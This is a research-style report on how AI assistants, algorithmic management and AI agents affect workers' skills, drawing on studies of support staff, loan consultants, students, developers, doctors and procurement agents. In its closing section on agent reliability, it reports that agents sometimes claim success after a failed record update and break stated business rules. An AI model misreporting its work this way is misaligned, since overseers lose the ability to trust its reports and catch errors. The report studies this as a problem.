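The company may also lose expertise. Its most skilled staff followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, and this increase was as fast as everyone else's, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. If they stop working out new solutions, the developer will have fewer good examples to train later versions on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant during the study, but the support questions changed little in that time, so old solutions still worked.

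### Why suggesting a reply may teach

Tsipursky (2026) hypothesizes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that people learn from such a tool when they revise its suggestion, see how the customer reacts and then handle the next case. No study has tested this directly, but it fits the outage results.

If a customer can't log in, for example, the assistant might suggest asking whether caps lock is on. The support worker, who has read the complaint and may have had another idea, sends the question and learns within a minute whether it helped. After a few dozen such chats, the worker is likely to think of the question unprompted. AccComp's accountants seldom got feedback like this on the reports their program produced.

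The support staff also still did some of their work unaided. Even on a normal day, 30 to 40 per cent of their chats came without any suggestions, and they followed an average of only 38 per cent of the suggestions they did get. They may have stayed in practice because the tool was less complete.

That protection could weaken over time. At Taobao, staff sent more suggestions unchanged over the four weeks, while the share they edited stayed about the same. They could still see how customers responded, but they were revising a smaller proportion of the suggestions they used, which may have reduced their learning if people learn partly by revising.

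Service workers lose most of their practice if the software conducts the conversation itself. Suppose ten people handle 20 chats each a day, and software then takes over 180 of the 200. If one person stays to handle the other 20, she has as many conversations as before, all of them difficult, and should keep her skills at least for that kind of problem. Her eventual replacement will have no easy ones to learn on. But if the software also works out answers to those 20 and she only approves a summary, she no longer chooses what to ask the customer or sees which question revealed the fault.

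## What does algorithmic management do to workers' judgement?

Support staff with an AI assistant could ignore its suggestions. Workers under algorithmic management often have less choice, because the software assigns their tasks, measures how they do them, or makes decisions that used to be theirs. Researchers know a good deal about the decisions workers lose this way, but much less about whether workers then lose the ability to make them.

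### Six ways to manage people with software

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control work. It starts from an older idea, that employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and identifies two ways algorithms help with each. The paper does not sort these six mechanisms by their effect on skill, but the last column of the table gives the most likely effect of each.

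| Mechanism | Example | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending (directing) | A retail technology company analysed fashion buyers' past choices to recommend what to stock | Skill, if buyers stop choosing for themselves |
| Restricting (directing) | A hospital limited when pharmacy assistants could load the stock robot | Discretion |
| Recording (evaluating) | A consulting firm tracked how long tasks took and alerted managers to projects going off course | Effort |
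| Rating (evaluating) | A company combined ratings from managers, colleagues and clients into one score for each contractor | Effort |
| Replacing (disciplining) | Ride-hailing platforms cut off drivers with low ratings | Effort and job security |
| Rewarding (disciplining) | An employer turned closing sales into a basketball game with an on-screen score | Effort |

A recommendation may leave most of a worker's judgement intact. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors. Using software, the charity found that the word "ibuprofen" in a message was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. By moving such messages up the queue, it cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. The counsellors no longer chose whom to answer first, but they still had to work out what to say. A fashion buyer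 who follows recommendations about what to stock gives up a much larger part of the job.

Amazon's warehouse software put goods wherever there was space, so similar items were no longer kept together. When the software broke down, workers had no way to find anything. There had never been a layout that a person could learn, so this is closer to missed skill formation than to skill erosion.

Recording and rating workers could help them learn if someone explained the results. On many online platforms, workers could not find out why a score had fallen and had no manager to ask. But at a digital marketing agency, managers talked with the employees whose work the software recorded. Kellogg and colleagues report that this reduced stress and encouraged learning.

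### How common is it?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. According to its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of managers in the United States worked for firms that used at least one. The figure averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan. In the four European countries, tools that give instructions (69 per cent) were about twice as common as tools that evaluate performance (35 per cent).

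The European Commission surveyed workers instead, telephoning 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 24 per cent of workers had their working hours allocated automatically, and 21 per cent had their tasks allocated that way, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025).

These figures are much lower than the OECD's, but the two are compatible. If a firm uses scheduling software for 50 of its 500 employees, the OECD counts the firm as a user, while the Commission's survey would find that only a tenth of its staff are affected. The OECD also counts simple monitoring, such as recording working hours, which the Commission measures separately.

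In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers thought the software had improved their own decisions. They said it gave them more information and autonomy and made them faster. Sixty per cent also reported a greater need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data, and only 3 per cent reported less need. As with the plant managers whose firms had ERP systems, the software seems to have given managers more authority.

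But these are managers' opinions of their own decisions, and they don't measure the skill of either managers or workers. More worryingly, 27 per cent of the managers who used such tools reported that people could not follow the software's logic, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A manager who can't follow the logic behind a recommendation will have trouble telling when it is wrong.

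### What European workers report

The Commission's researchers also compared working conditions under different combinations of software. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) found more stress and less autonomy in two groups. The first, about 7 per cent of workers and mostly in sectors such as mining and transport, had their location tracked and received automated directions. The second, about 2 per cent, were subject to all the main types of monitoring and algorithmic management at once.

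The combination of monitoring and evaluation typical of offices looked less harmful. About 9 per cent of workers had software that monitored their computer use, calls or messages and also helped to evaluate them, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant harm to their working conditions. This is relevant to procurement and administration because clerical workers were the most likely to have software evaluate them.

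*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a Commission working paper based on the same survey, found that the links with lower autonomy and more intense work appeared almost only in central and eastern Europe. The paper attributes this to labour-market institutions that protect workers elsewhere. Employers may also choose this software for jobs that already allow little autonomy, and a survey taken at one time can't easily separate the two explanations. Suarez-Vergne, Hemmert and colleagues (2026) have since published profiles of all 27 countries, which should help researchers compare them.

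None of these findings are about skill. Looking closely at one workplace helps show what happens to expertise when software takes over a decision.

### A bank takes lending decisions away from its consultants

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) studied a German banking group with about 135,000 employees. Its loan consultants had used a program that recommended decisions, which they could change or ignore. In 2017, the program's supplier launched a version that approved or rejected private loans of up to $100,000 and set the terms itself. The consultants entered the customer's details and passed on the answer, but they couldn't overrule it.

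Strich and colleagues describe a customer called Tim, who wants to borrow $80,000 to renovate his house, and a consultant called Sarah, who has known him for years. Under the old process, Sarah would check his documents and notice that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. She would approve the loan anyway because she knows him, and he would have the money in just under four weeks. With the CleverLoan system, she types in his details and within minutes sees a rejection, along with a guide to explaining it. Tim offers to pay more interest, but Sarah can't change the decision.

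Sarah's judgement may not have been especially good. Main Finance blamed its high default rate partly on consultants' subjective and inconsistent decisions, and Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell after the bank introduced CleverLoan. They don't give figures or compare the bank with a similar one, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a bank can plausibly make better loans while its consultants exercise less judgement.

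Strich and colleagues interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the supplier in 2019. The consultants who had worked there before CleverLoan mostly disliked it. They had needed special training and long experience to decide on loans, and one compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor whom people went to for advice. Now they felt like data-entry assistants, and most said the system had deskilled them.

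Other consultants were new to the bank or had previously greeted customers and filled in transfer forms at the reception or service desk. They were much happier. After a short training course, they had the same job description as the experts. One was relieved that "you can't actually make mistakes" because the system made the decision.

### A promotion for novices, an emptier job for experts

Both groups were describing the same job. The lending decision had been its hardest part and had kept service staff out. Once CleverLoan made that decision, consultants mainly collected information, explained the result and looked after the customer, much of which service staff already knew how to do. As in Autor and Thompson's account of inventory clerks, removing the most expert task opened the job to more people.

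This was a promotion for the former receptionist, but Sarah lost the work that had taken her longest to learn. Both could now meet with Tim and arrange a loan, but neither had Sarah's old authority to decide whether he got it.

This is strong evidence of job deskilling. Braverman would have expected the bank to use that deskilling to cut pay, but Strich and colleagues don't report that it did. Main Finance had too many service staff and too few qualified consultants, and managers said they did not intend to lay consultants off. German labour law also often prevents employers from dismissing staff or cutting their pay on the grounds that technology has taken over their tasks. A job can therefore be deskilled without its pay falling straight away.

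There is less evidence that the experienced consultants lost skill themselves. Nobody tested them on loan applications without CleverLoan. One said that experienced staff would know what to do if the system went offline, while newcomers would be helpless. That may be true, but this consultant had an obvious interest in saying so. The automatic version had also been available for only about two years, which left the consultants little time to forget much.

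The newcomers probably missed a chance to learn how to judge a loan. They could ask the supplier questions by live chat, which spared them the embarrassment of asking a colleague. This helped them get through customer meetings, but they may have talked less with colleagues who had that skill. Some newcomers struggled to explain rejections convincingly. Strich and colleagues warn that errors could go unnoticed if consultants don't know enough to question the system.

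The bank may have lost expertise too. Only a few people at the supplier knew CleverLoan's lending criteria, and they did not share them with the bank's staff or managers. The system learned from repayment data that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default. After the supplier's management board approved a new criterion, the system began to refuse anyone who had lived there for less than six months. Lending to new arrivals raises questions of both risk and fairness, which a bank would normally want its own experts to decide.

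### Workers who kept some of their judgement

Some of the experienced consultants used their knowledge in other ways. CleverLoan alerted them when a customer had applied for a loan elsewhere, so they could call and offer to combine the customer's debts into one. They also spent more time on savings plans and other products. This work could broaden a consultant's skills, but CleverLoan suggested many of the products, and a consultant who only reads out suggestions won't learn much.

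A few consultants tried to get their old power back by altering the data they entered. It took some skill to work out something about how the system made decisions, but they were also falsifying records to help customers they liked. The supplier responded with software to detect suspicious patterns. Their tampering is evidence that the consultants still had opinions about who should get a loan, but we can't infer from it that those opinions were sound.

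Workers have more room for judgement when they interpret the software's output themselves. Kellogg and colleagues describe a study by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman of a police organisation that introduced software to predict crime. The organisation created the job of intelligence officer, partly to get other officers to follow the predictions. But these intelligence officers began to direct police work according to their own, largely subjective interpretations. In another police department, studied by Karunakaran, crime analysts gained responsibility because they were the ones who could collect, clean and combine the data the software needed.

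Both groups gained discretion, and the analysts probably also gained skill, since people who prepare data learn what is missing from it. Neither finding means that the police made better decisions. An intelligence officer's hunch could be better or worse than the prediction, and we would have to compare both with actual crimes to find out.

Salespeople at a telecommunications company had a worse experience. Software recommended which customers to approach without explaining why, and its recommendations often conflicted with their own judgement. They earned commission, so they had good reason to care whether the recommendations were right. They pretended to follow them but kept using their own judgement. The company eventually fired many of them and lost whatever they knew about its customers.

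Strich and colleagues cite a study by Nelson and Irwin in which librarians first dismissed internet search engines, then learned to use them and built a new role around them. Librarians could see when a search returned poor results and try another. Loan consultants couldn't work with CleverLoan this way, because they could only submit the form and read the answer.

### When lost discretion becomes lost skill

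Suppose two purchasing clerks each handle 40 requests a day. Software decides which request the first clerk handles next and times her work, but she still compares the suppliers and picks one. The second clerk can work in any order and at any pace, but software picks the supplier for 36 of his requests and he only confirms its choice.

She has less control over her day than he does, and would probably report less autonomy in a survey. But she practises choosing a supplier 40 times a day, whereas he does so four times. If the software in both offices failed after five years, she would probably be better at choosing suppliers without it. Surveys of autonomy can therefore be a misleading guide to workers' skill.

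Automatic scheduling, the most common form of algorithmic management in the EU, mostly resembles the first office. Automatic task allocation is harder to classify. If software sends a clerk only price disputes because she settles them quickly, she will get very good at them but may forget how to handle a missing delivery. If it gives everyone a mixture of tasks, it may not harm their skills.

Workers who lose the authority to decide can still practise their judgement. Sarah could form her own view of every applicant before she clicked the button. CleverLoan also notified consultants when customers missed payments, so she could learn how some of the approved loans had turned out. But she would never learn whether the customers she trusted but the system rejected would have repaid, and those are the cases in which she most needs to know whether she was right.

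She would also have little reason to make the effort, since her view could not change the outcome. AccComp's accountants became inattentive even though they could correct their program's figures, and it would be surprising if people without that authority were more attentive. So it is reasonable to predict that loan consultants who use CleverLoan for many years will lose skill, but the 2019 interviews can't confirm this because they took place too early and used the wrong kind of question.

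### How far evidence from platform work applies to offices

Many of the harshest examples of algorithmic management come from ride-hailing, food delivery and online freelancing, where control is much tighter than in most workplaces. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes a survey in which three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said someone monitored their communications, and half reported screen surveillance. In the Commission's survey of all EU workers, 37 per cent said their employer digitally monitored their hours, 12 per cent their calls or emails, and 11 per cent their computer use. The questions were not identical, but wording is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

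Platform workers are also usually contractors, and a company can remove them automatically when their ratings fall. An accounts clerk normally has an employment contract and a manager who can make an exception. This may be why Social Europe's *Digitalisation and job quality* reports that employees' autonomy does not differ significantly with digitalisation, while freelancers' autonomy suffers.

The work differs too. Someone who labels images for a few cents each has little expertise to lose, so even if they lost all control over the work, that would be weak evidence about what happens to an experienced buyer. A driver's complaint about an unfair rating also doesn't show that the driver has become worse at driving.

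The findings about explanation should transfer better. Kellogg and colleagues found that platform workers often had nobody to help them understand a problem or tell them what had worked. An office can create the same difficulty without firing anyone. If a new purchasing clerk sends a request through an approval system and gets only the word "rejected", she doesn't know whether the price, the supplier or the budget code was wrong. Unless someone tells her, she may learn by trial and error how to get requests approved without learning what makes a good purchase.

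## What do studies of AI use already show about skill?

Nobody tested the German loan consultants without their software, but researchers who study newer AI tools often test people without the tools. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes this unaided performance from AI-assisted performance. Most of these tests so far involve students, programmers and doctors who used chatbots or image-reading software, not agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about purchasing clerks.

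### Students who practised with a chatbot

Tsipursky describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. One group practised mathematics in the ordinary way, and another practised with a chatbot that could give them the answers. A third group used a chatbot designed as a tutor, which encouraged them to work on each problem instead of just supplying the solution. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

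During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them.

Suppose students without AI average 40 marks out of 100 in practice and 60 in the exam. With the unrestricted chatbot, they would average about 59 in practice and 50 in the exam. With the tutor, they would average about 91 in practice but still about 60 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would think both tools worked very well.

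This is missed skill formation, because the students were still learning the material and had little skill to lose. The tutor prevented the harm, and students got far more problems right while using it, but they did not clearly learn more than they would have from ordinary practice.

The main objection to applying this result to offices is that school exercises exist only to teach. Copying an answer defeats their purpose, whereas a clerk who copies a correct answer has still paid the supplier. The experiment also did not measure the effects of years of use.

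### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Nearly all had been coding for at least four years, but Trio was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked.

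Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that asked them to explain concepts, read code and find errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, because people can easily look up the exact wording of a command. The quiz therefore tested roughly the skills needed to check AI-written code, which Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says people will still need. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

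*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent. The AI group did especially badly at finding errors. Its average was about a quarter lower than the other group's, a larger drop than the 17 per cent in the school experiment. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average developer with AI would have scored below about three quarters of those without it.

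The assistant did not make the developers significantly faster on average either. Some asked it as many as 15 questions, or spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How the developers used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
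| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it do the whole task | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went along | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

Developers in the first three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. In both the first and fourth rows the assistant wrote the code, but developers in the first row spent a few more minutes making sense of it. These differences are only suggestive. The AI group had 26 people, so each average covers only a few of them, and they chose how to use the assistant. The more curious or capable developers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

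The randomised comparison between the two halves is stronger evidence, but it covers one short session with a quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which probably discouraged people from stopping to learn. Six developers without AI had full marks on an earlier quiz about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group, so the groups were not perfectly matched. The result is again missed skill formation. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

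### Doctors who went back to working unaided

Researchers looking for skill erosion need to study people who already have the skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors had it only on some days, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before it arrived with their unaided work in the three months after.

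*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors, working unaided, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. That is a fall of six percentage points, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The main objection is that the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the time of year may have made a difference.

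If the fall is real, it is the best evidence here of experienced people getting worse. But the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. They were hardly out of practice, since they still averaged about 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the later period, down from 42. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Doctors could probably recover from that much faster than from forgetting what to look for.

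A newer Norwegian study, which shares a researcher (Mori) with the Polish one, supports this more hopeful reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after stopping. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

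| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Part of this gain seemed to last afterwards, probably because they were seeing different patients by then. It almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

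Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is removed. Their figures make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 per cent after adjustment. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the change in the odds of finding a polyp plausibly lies between a 24 per cent fall and a 12 per cent rise.

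The two studies measured slightly different things, however. The Norwegian study did not count tiny polyps, so it would have missed any decline in the doctors' ability to spot them. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, which suggests they never relied on it much and so had little reason to lose skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage, too few to say much about them.

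Pedersen and colleagues also cite a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection over the three years after doctors began using AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. But doctors also gained ordinary experience during those years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

### Office tasks and recruitment

Two studies that Shen and Tamkin summarise involve work closer to administration. In a study by Wu and colleagues, people used AI for tasks such as writing a performance review or a welcoming email. They did better with AI, but not on later tasks that they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same when consultants without technical training used AI for data science. They called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the extra ability when they stopped using it.

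Neither finding shows that anyone lost skill. If a consultant can't build a statistical model in January, builds one with AI in February and still can't build one alone in March, she hasn't lost any skill. But she may have missed a chance to learn in February, and an employer would be wrong to put her in charge of checking other people's models.

Recruiters have reported both gaining and losing skill when they use AI. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used AI in hiring. One had ChatGPT write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and she could now do a common type of lookup by herself. Another pasted in job descriptions and asked AI to explain the technology in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates. But she also had AI write her screening questions, and thought she would know far more if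 someone trained her.

The clearest worries came from junior recruiters. One was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared she couldn't do her job without it. She had only a year's experience, so she seems to have missed the chance to build skills rather than lost ones she had. Some of what Surati and colleagues call deskilling is less serious. A recruiter who no longer has the patience to read a long résumé after months of AI summaries may still judge it well if she reads it.

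More worryingly, one director's team assessed candidates with an AI-written scoring sheet and ranked them wrongly because nobody noticed that the seventh item shouldn't have been there. The team may have had the skill to spot the error but not looked, as happened with AccComp's accountants. Recruiters also tended to say they were in full control, even when they forwarded AI-approved candidates without checking the AI's choice.

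Surati and colleagues conclude that AI brought small gains in efficiency but considerable deskilling. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They did not test anyone's skill. They interviewed only 19 of the 560 people they approached on LinkedIn, and those who agreed may have had stronger opinions than most. They also worded their questions to make deskilling easier to admit, which may have drawn honest answers but could also have encouraged people to report a loss they had hardly noticed.

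### From doing the task to supervising it

If AI does more of the work, employees may spend their time checking its output. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe this shift at more than 20 mostly large companies that they and their MIT colleagues studied between 2023 and 2025. Some customer-service staff, for example, now oversee a chatbot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves.

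The investment firm MFS offers an example from administrative work. When a potential client sent it questions, a team used to collect answers from experts across the firm. MFS wanted AI to draft the answers from material the firm had already approved, so that the team would only have to edit them. The team would still need to tell a good answer from a bad one, but it would have fewer reasons to talk to the experts, and a new member might have learned a lot from those conversations. Armstrong and Shah call this kind of task the "cafeteria problem", because employees used to find the right expert in the cafeteria.

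Armstrong and Shah found that AI had no consistent effect on the skill jobs required. Some companies wanted AI to let less skilled people do a task, while others needed as much expertise as before or more. They conclude that employers have a lot of choice, as Zuboff argued about earlier computers. They also note that supervisory jobs can be interesting and well paid, as they are for nuclear plant operators, or poorly paid, as they often are for people who mind factory machines.

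This evidence is about jobs, not what workers can do. Most of the people interviewed were managers, and many of the examples describe what a company hoped AI would do. A manager who says staff have moved up to supervising may not know whether those workers could still do the task themselves.

### Imagined risks and observed ones

Studies of agents' effects on skill are harder to find than predictions about them. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, mapped the risks of using agents at work. They had a language model write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong, based on descriptions of 2,078 office and other computer-based tasks. About 21 per cent of the scenarios involved what they call capability erosion, mostly workers who stop questioning or checking the agent's output.

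None of these 8,356 scenarios is an observed event. Forty-five workers rated a sample of them and generally found them plausible, but a plausible story can still be rare or untrue. La Malfa and colleagues say themselves that the percentages don't estimate how often such things happen in real workplaces. (They added 233 real incidents and failures when they drew up their categories, but the 21 per cent doesn't include these.)

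They also report that 97 per cent of the erosion scenarios involved agents that assist a worker rather than replace one, and take this as a warning that assistance isn't automatically safe. The warning may be right, but the figure is weak support for it. If an agent has replaced the worker, nobody is left in the job to lose the skill, so a language model would naturally put most stories about fading skills in the assistance group. The map is more useful as a checklist of what might go wrong, which a firm can work through before it buys an agent.

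### Why the results differ

The school experiment gives the strongest evidence that a tool's design matters, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random. An assistant that gives complete answers lets people finish without thinking about the problem, while one that makes them work on it can avoid the resulting harm to their skills. The developers' quiz scores fit this pattern, but scores also differed widely among developers who used the same assistant, so design can't be the whole explanation. An employer who buys a tool that offers explanations can't assume that staff will read them.

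The effect on skill also depends on the task, partly because tasks differ in the feedback they give. The customer-support staff who worked at least as fast as before during AI outages could see at once whether a suggestion had helped the customer. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out at the time, so nothing prompts them to look more carefully. Many administrative errors are more like the missed adenoma. If a clerk approves an invoice that is $192 too high, the supplier may well not mention it.

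People also need to know which tasks the AI is bad at. In another experiment Tsipursky describes, with 758 knowledge workers, those using AI did better on 18 tasks that suited it but were less likely to solve a task researchers had chosen because it didn't suit AI. This was poor judgement while using AI, not a loss of skill, but someone who never learned to do the task without AI would presumably find such errors harder to catch.

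Most of these studies are short. The developers worked with AI for 35 minutes at most, and the Polish study covered three months of AI use. But AccComp's accountants had their program for at least seven years, or more than a decade according to Lenharo. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap between controlled experiments, which can measure learning but only on a small scale, and records of everyday AI use, which cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning.

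Short studies may overstate the harm to skill if people learn to use AI more thoughtfully after the first few weeks. But they can easily miss slow skill erosion, and they can't show what happens when the people who remember the old method retire. Most of AccComp's accountants who had done the work by hand would probably have passed a skills test three months after their program arrived.

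## How do AI agents in procurement and administration differ from earlier systems?

The students, developers and recruiters in those studies mostly asked an AI tool for help and then finished the task themselves. An agent can finish the task for them, taking over some of the judgement that earlier office software left to clerks.

### What organisations use agents for

SAP's *Agentic AI can help CPOs automate work, cut costs* describes a typical use in accounts payable. A supplier emails about a late invoice. The agent checks whether the goods arrived, whether the invoice is eligible for payment and whether the firm has already paid it. It then suggests a few actions, and an employee chooses one. Agents can also collect information about suppliers from emails, PDFs and websites, compare their terms, and write a report recommending a supplier.

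Some firms let agents handle small, routine purchases such as office supplies and landscaping on their own. A partner at apsolut, a German consultancy, told SAP that customers in Europe were starting to leave low-value purchases entirely to agents. Often nobody had been overseeing such purchases, so these firms may have had little negotiating skill to lose. They have more to lose on larger contracts, which buyers spend years learning to negotiate. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade press article, describes agents negotiating supplier contracts while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them.

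Agents can do clerical work outside procurement too. OpenAI advertises that its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms and update customer records in a CRM system. But workers seem slow to use AI of any kind for records. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed adults by the research group Epoch AI. Only 25 per cent of those who maintain records used AI to do it, the lowest share for any of ten tasks. However, 20 per cent of all respondents said AI now did something they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. If that coworker was a junior, they have lost a chance to practise, even though nobody has automated their job.

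### Who approves what

The consulting firm BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and procurement leaders in 2026 and distinguished three ways of running an agent. The table shows how each one handles the invoice for 100 chairs when only 96 arrived.

| BCG's mode | What the agent does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Finds that four chairs are on back order and recommends asking for a corrected invoice | Decides, writes to the supplier and posts the payment |
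| Low-level autonomy | Prepares the email and the payment | Approves or rejects them |
| High-level autonomy | Emails the supplier and pays the corrected invoice | Handles only the cases the agent passes on |

A clear majority of the companies keep a person in control. BCG treats this caution as an obstacle, and 71 per cent of respondents named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier. One European retailer complained that its staff still spent time validating outputs and tracing data problems, but this work also gives them practice in noticing and correcting errors.

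BCG sells advice and SAP sells software, so both have an interest in companies using agents. Neither names the companies in these examples, so it is hard to check who approves what in practice.

Some American officials have been more open. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a disagreement between two of them. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, said the department no longer had the staff to keep a person involved in each AI task. He wants agents to do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep people involved.

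Rojas was describing a plan more than a working system, but his main reason for removing people was a lack of staff, not the quality of the agents. Canada's government made a similar mistake when it cut its pay advisors before it had a payroll system that worked.

### How well agents do office work

The most recent test of the leading models used tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

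In an earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Every result would have needed revision or been rejected, so an employer can't simply hand over 65 per cent of the work. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

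Epoch's staff do research and design, not purchasing. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) tested agents on 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP system. In some tasks, the agent had to cancel requests that broke company policy, cover the rest from stock or suppliers at the lowest cost, and invoice the customers.

The agents followed every rule in 25.9 per cent of attempts, and they also found the best solution in 17.4 per cent of all attempts. So when they followed the rules, they found the best solution about two thirds of the time. They failed mostly by breaking a stated rule, not by making a poor trade-off. An ERP system has nearly the opposite weakness, since it applies its rules every time, even when a rule makes no sense.

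The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in five attempts.

| How the agent worked | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote code that acted on the ERP system directly | 70.5% | 22.3% |
| Used the ERP system's web pages through a browser tool | 46.5% | 7.7% |
| Clicked and typed from screenshots | 56.0% | 9.5% |

These figures probably understate what the best agents can do now, because they combine strong and weak models, and the strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. On the other hand, a firm doesn't get five attempts at each purchase. Rana and Ivanov also made the rules and goals more explicit than many real requests do, and left out negotiation and asking a person for help.

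### Errors that look like finished work

Unlike an ERP rule, an AI agent may treat the same invoice differently from one run to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each. They found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it every time. In a simulated customer-service job, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, although the newest models broke the rules much less often.

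An agent's variable behaviour could help preserve skill, because a clerk who knows the agent is erratic has a reason to keep checking it. But a firm pays each invoice only once, so the clerk won't see that the agent might have handled it differently on another day. An agent's weak points are also harder to learn. A clerk can learn once that the ERP system ignores price differences below 3 per cent, but an agent might query a $2 difference on Monday and accept it on Tuesday. Variable behaviour probably protects skill only where staff can see the failures.

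Agents' errors can be hard to see because an agent that makes a mistake may still report that everything went well. An ERP system, by contrast, can hold a mismatched invoice until someone finds out why it doesn't match.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In tasks that involved changing a record, the software's first reply didn't make clear whether the change had gone through. Agents completed 67 of 180 attempts when the change had gone through, but only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. With clear replies, they completed 70. In about three quarters of the cases with an unclear reply, the agent didn't successfully check the record or retry the change. Some of these models were very weak (three couldn't complete any of the benchmark's ordinary tasks), so the best commercial agents may do much better.

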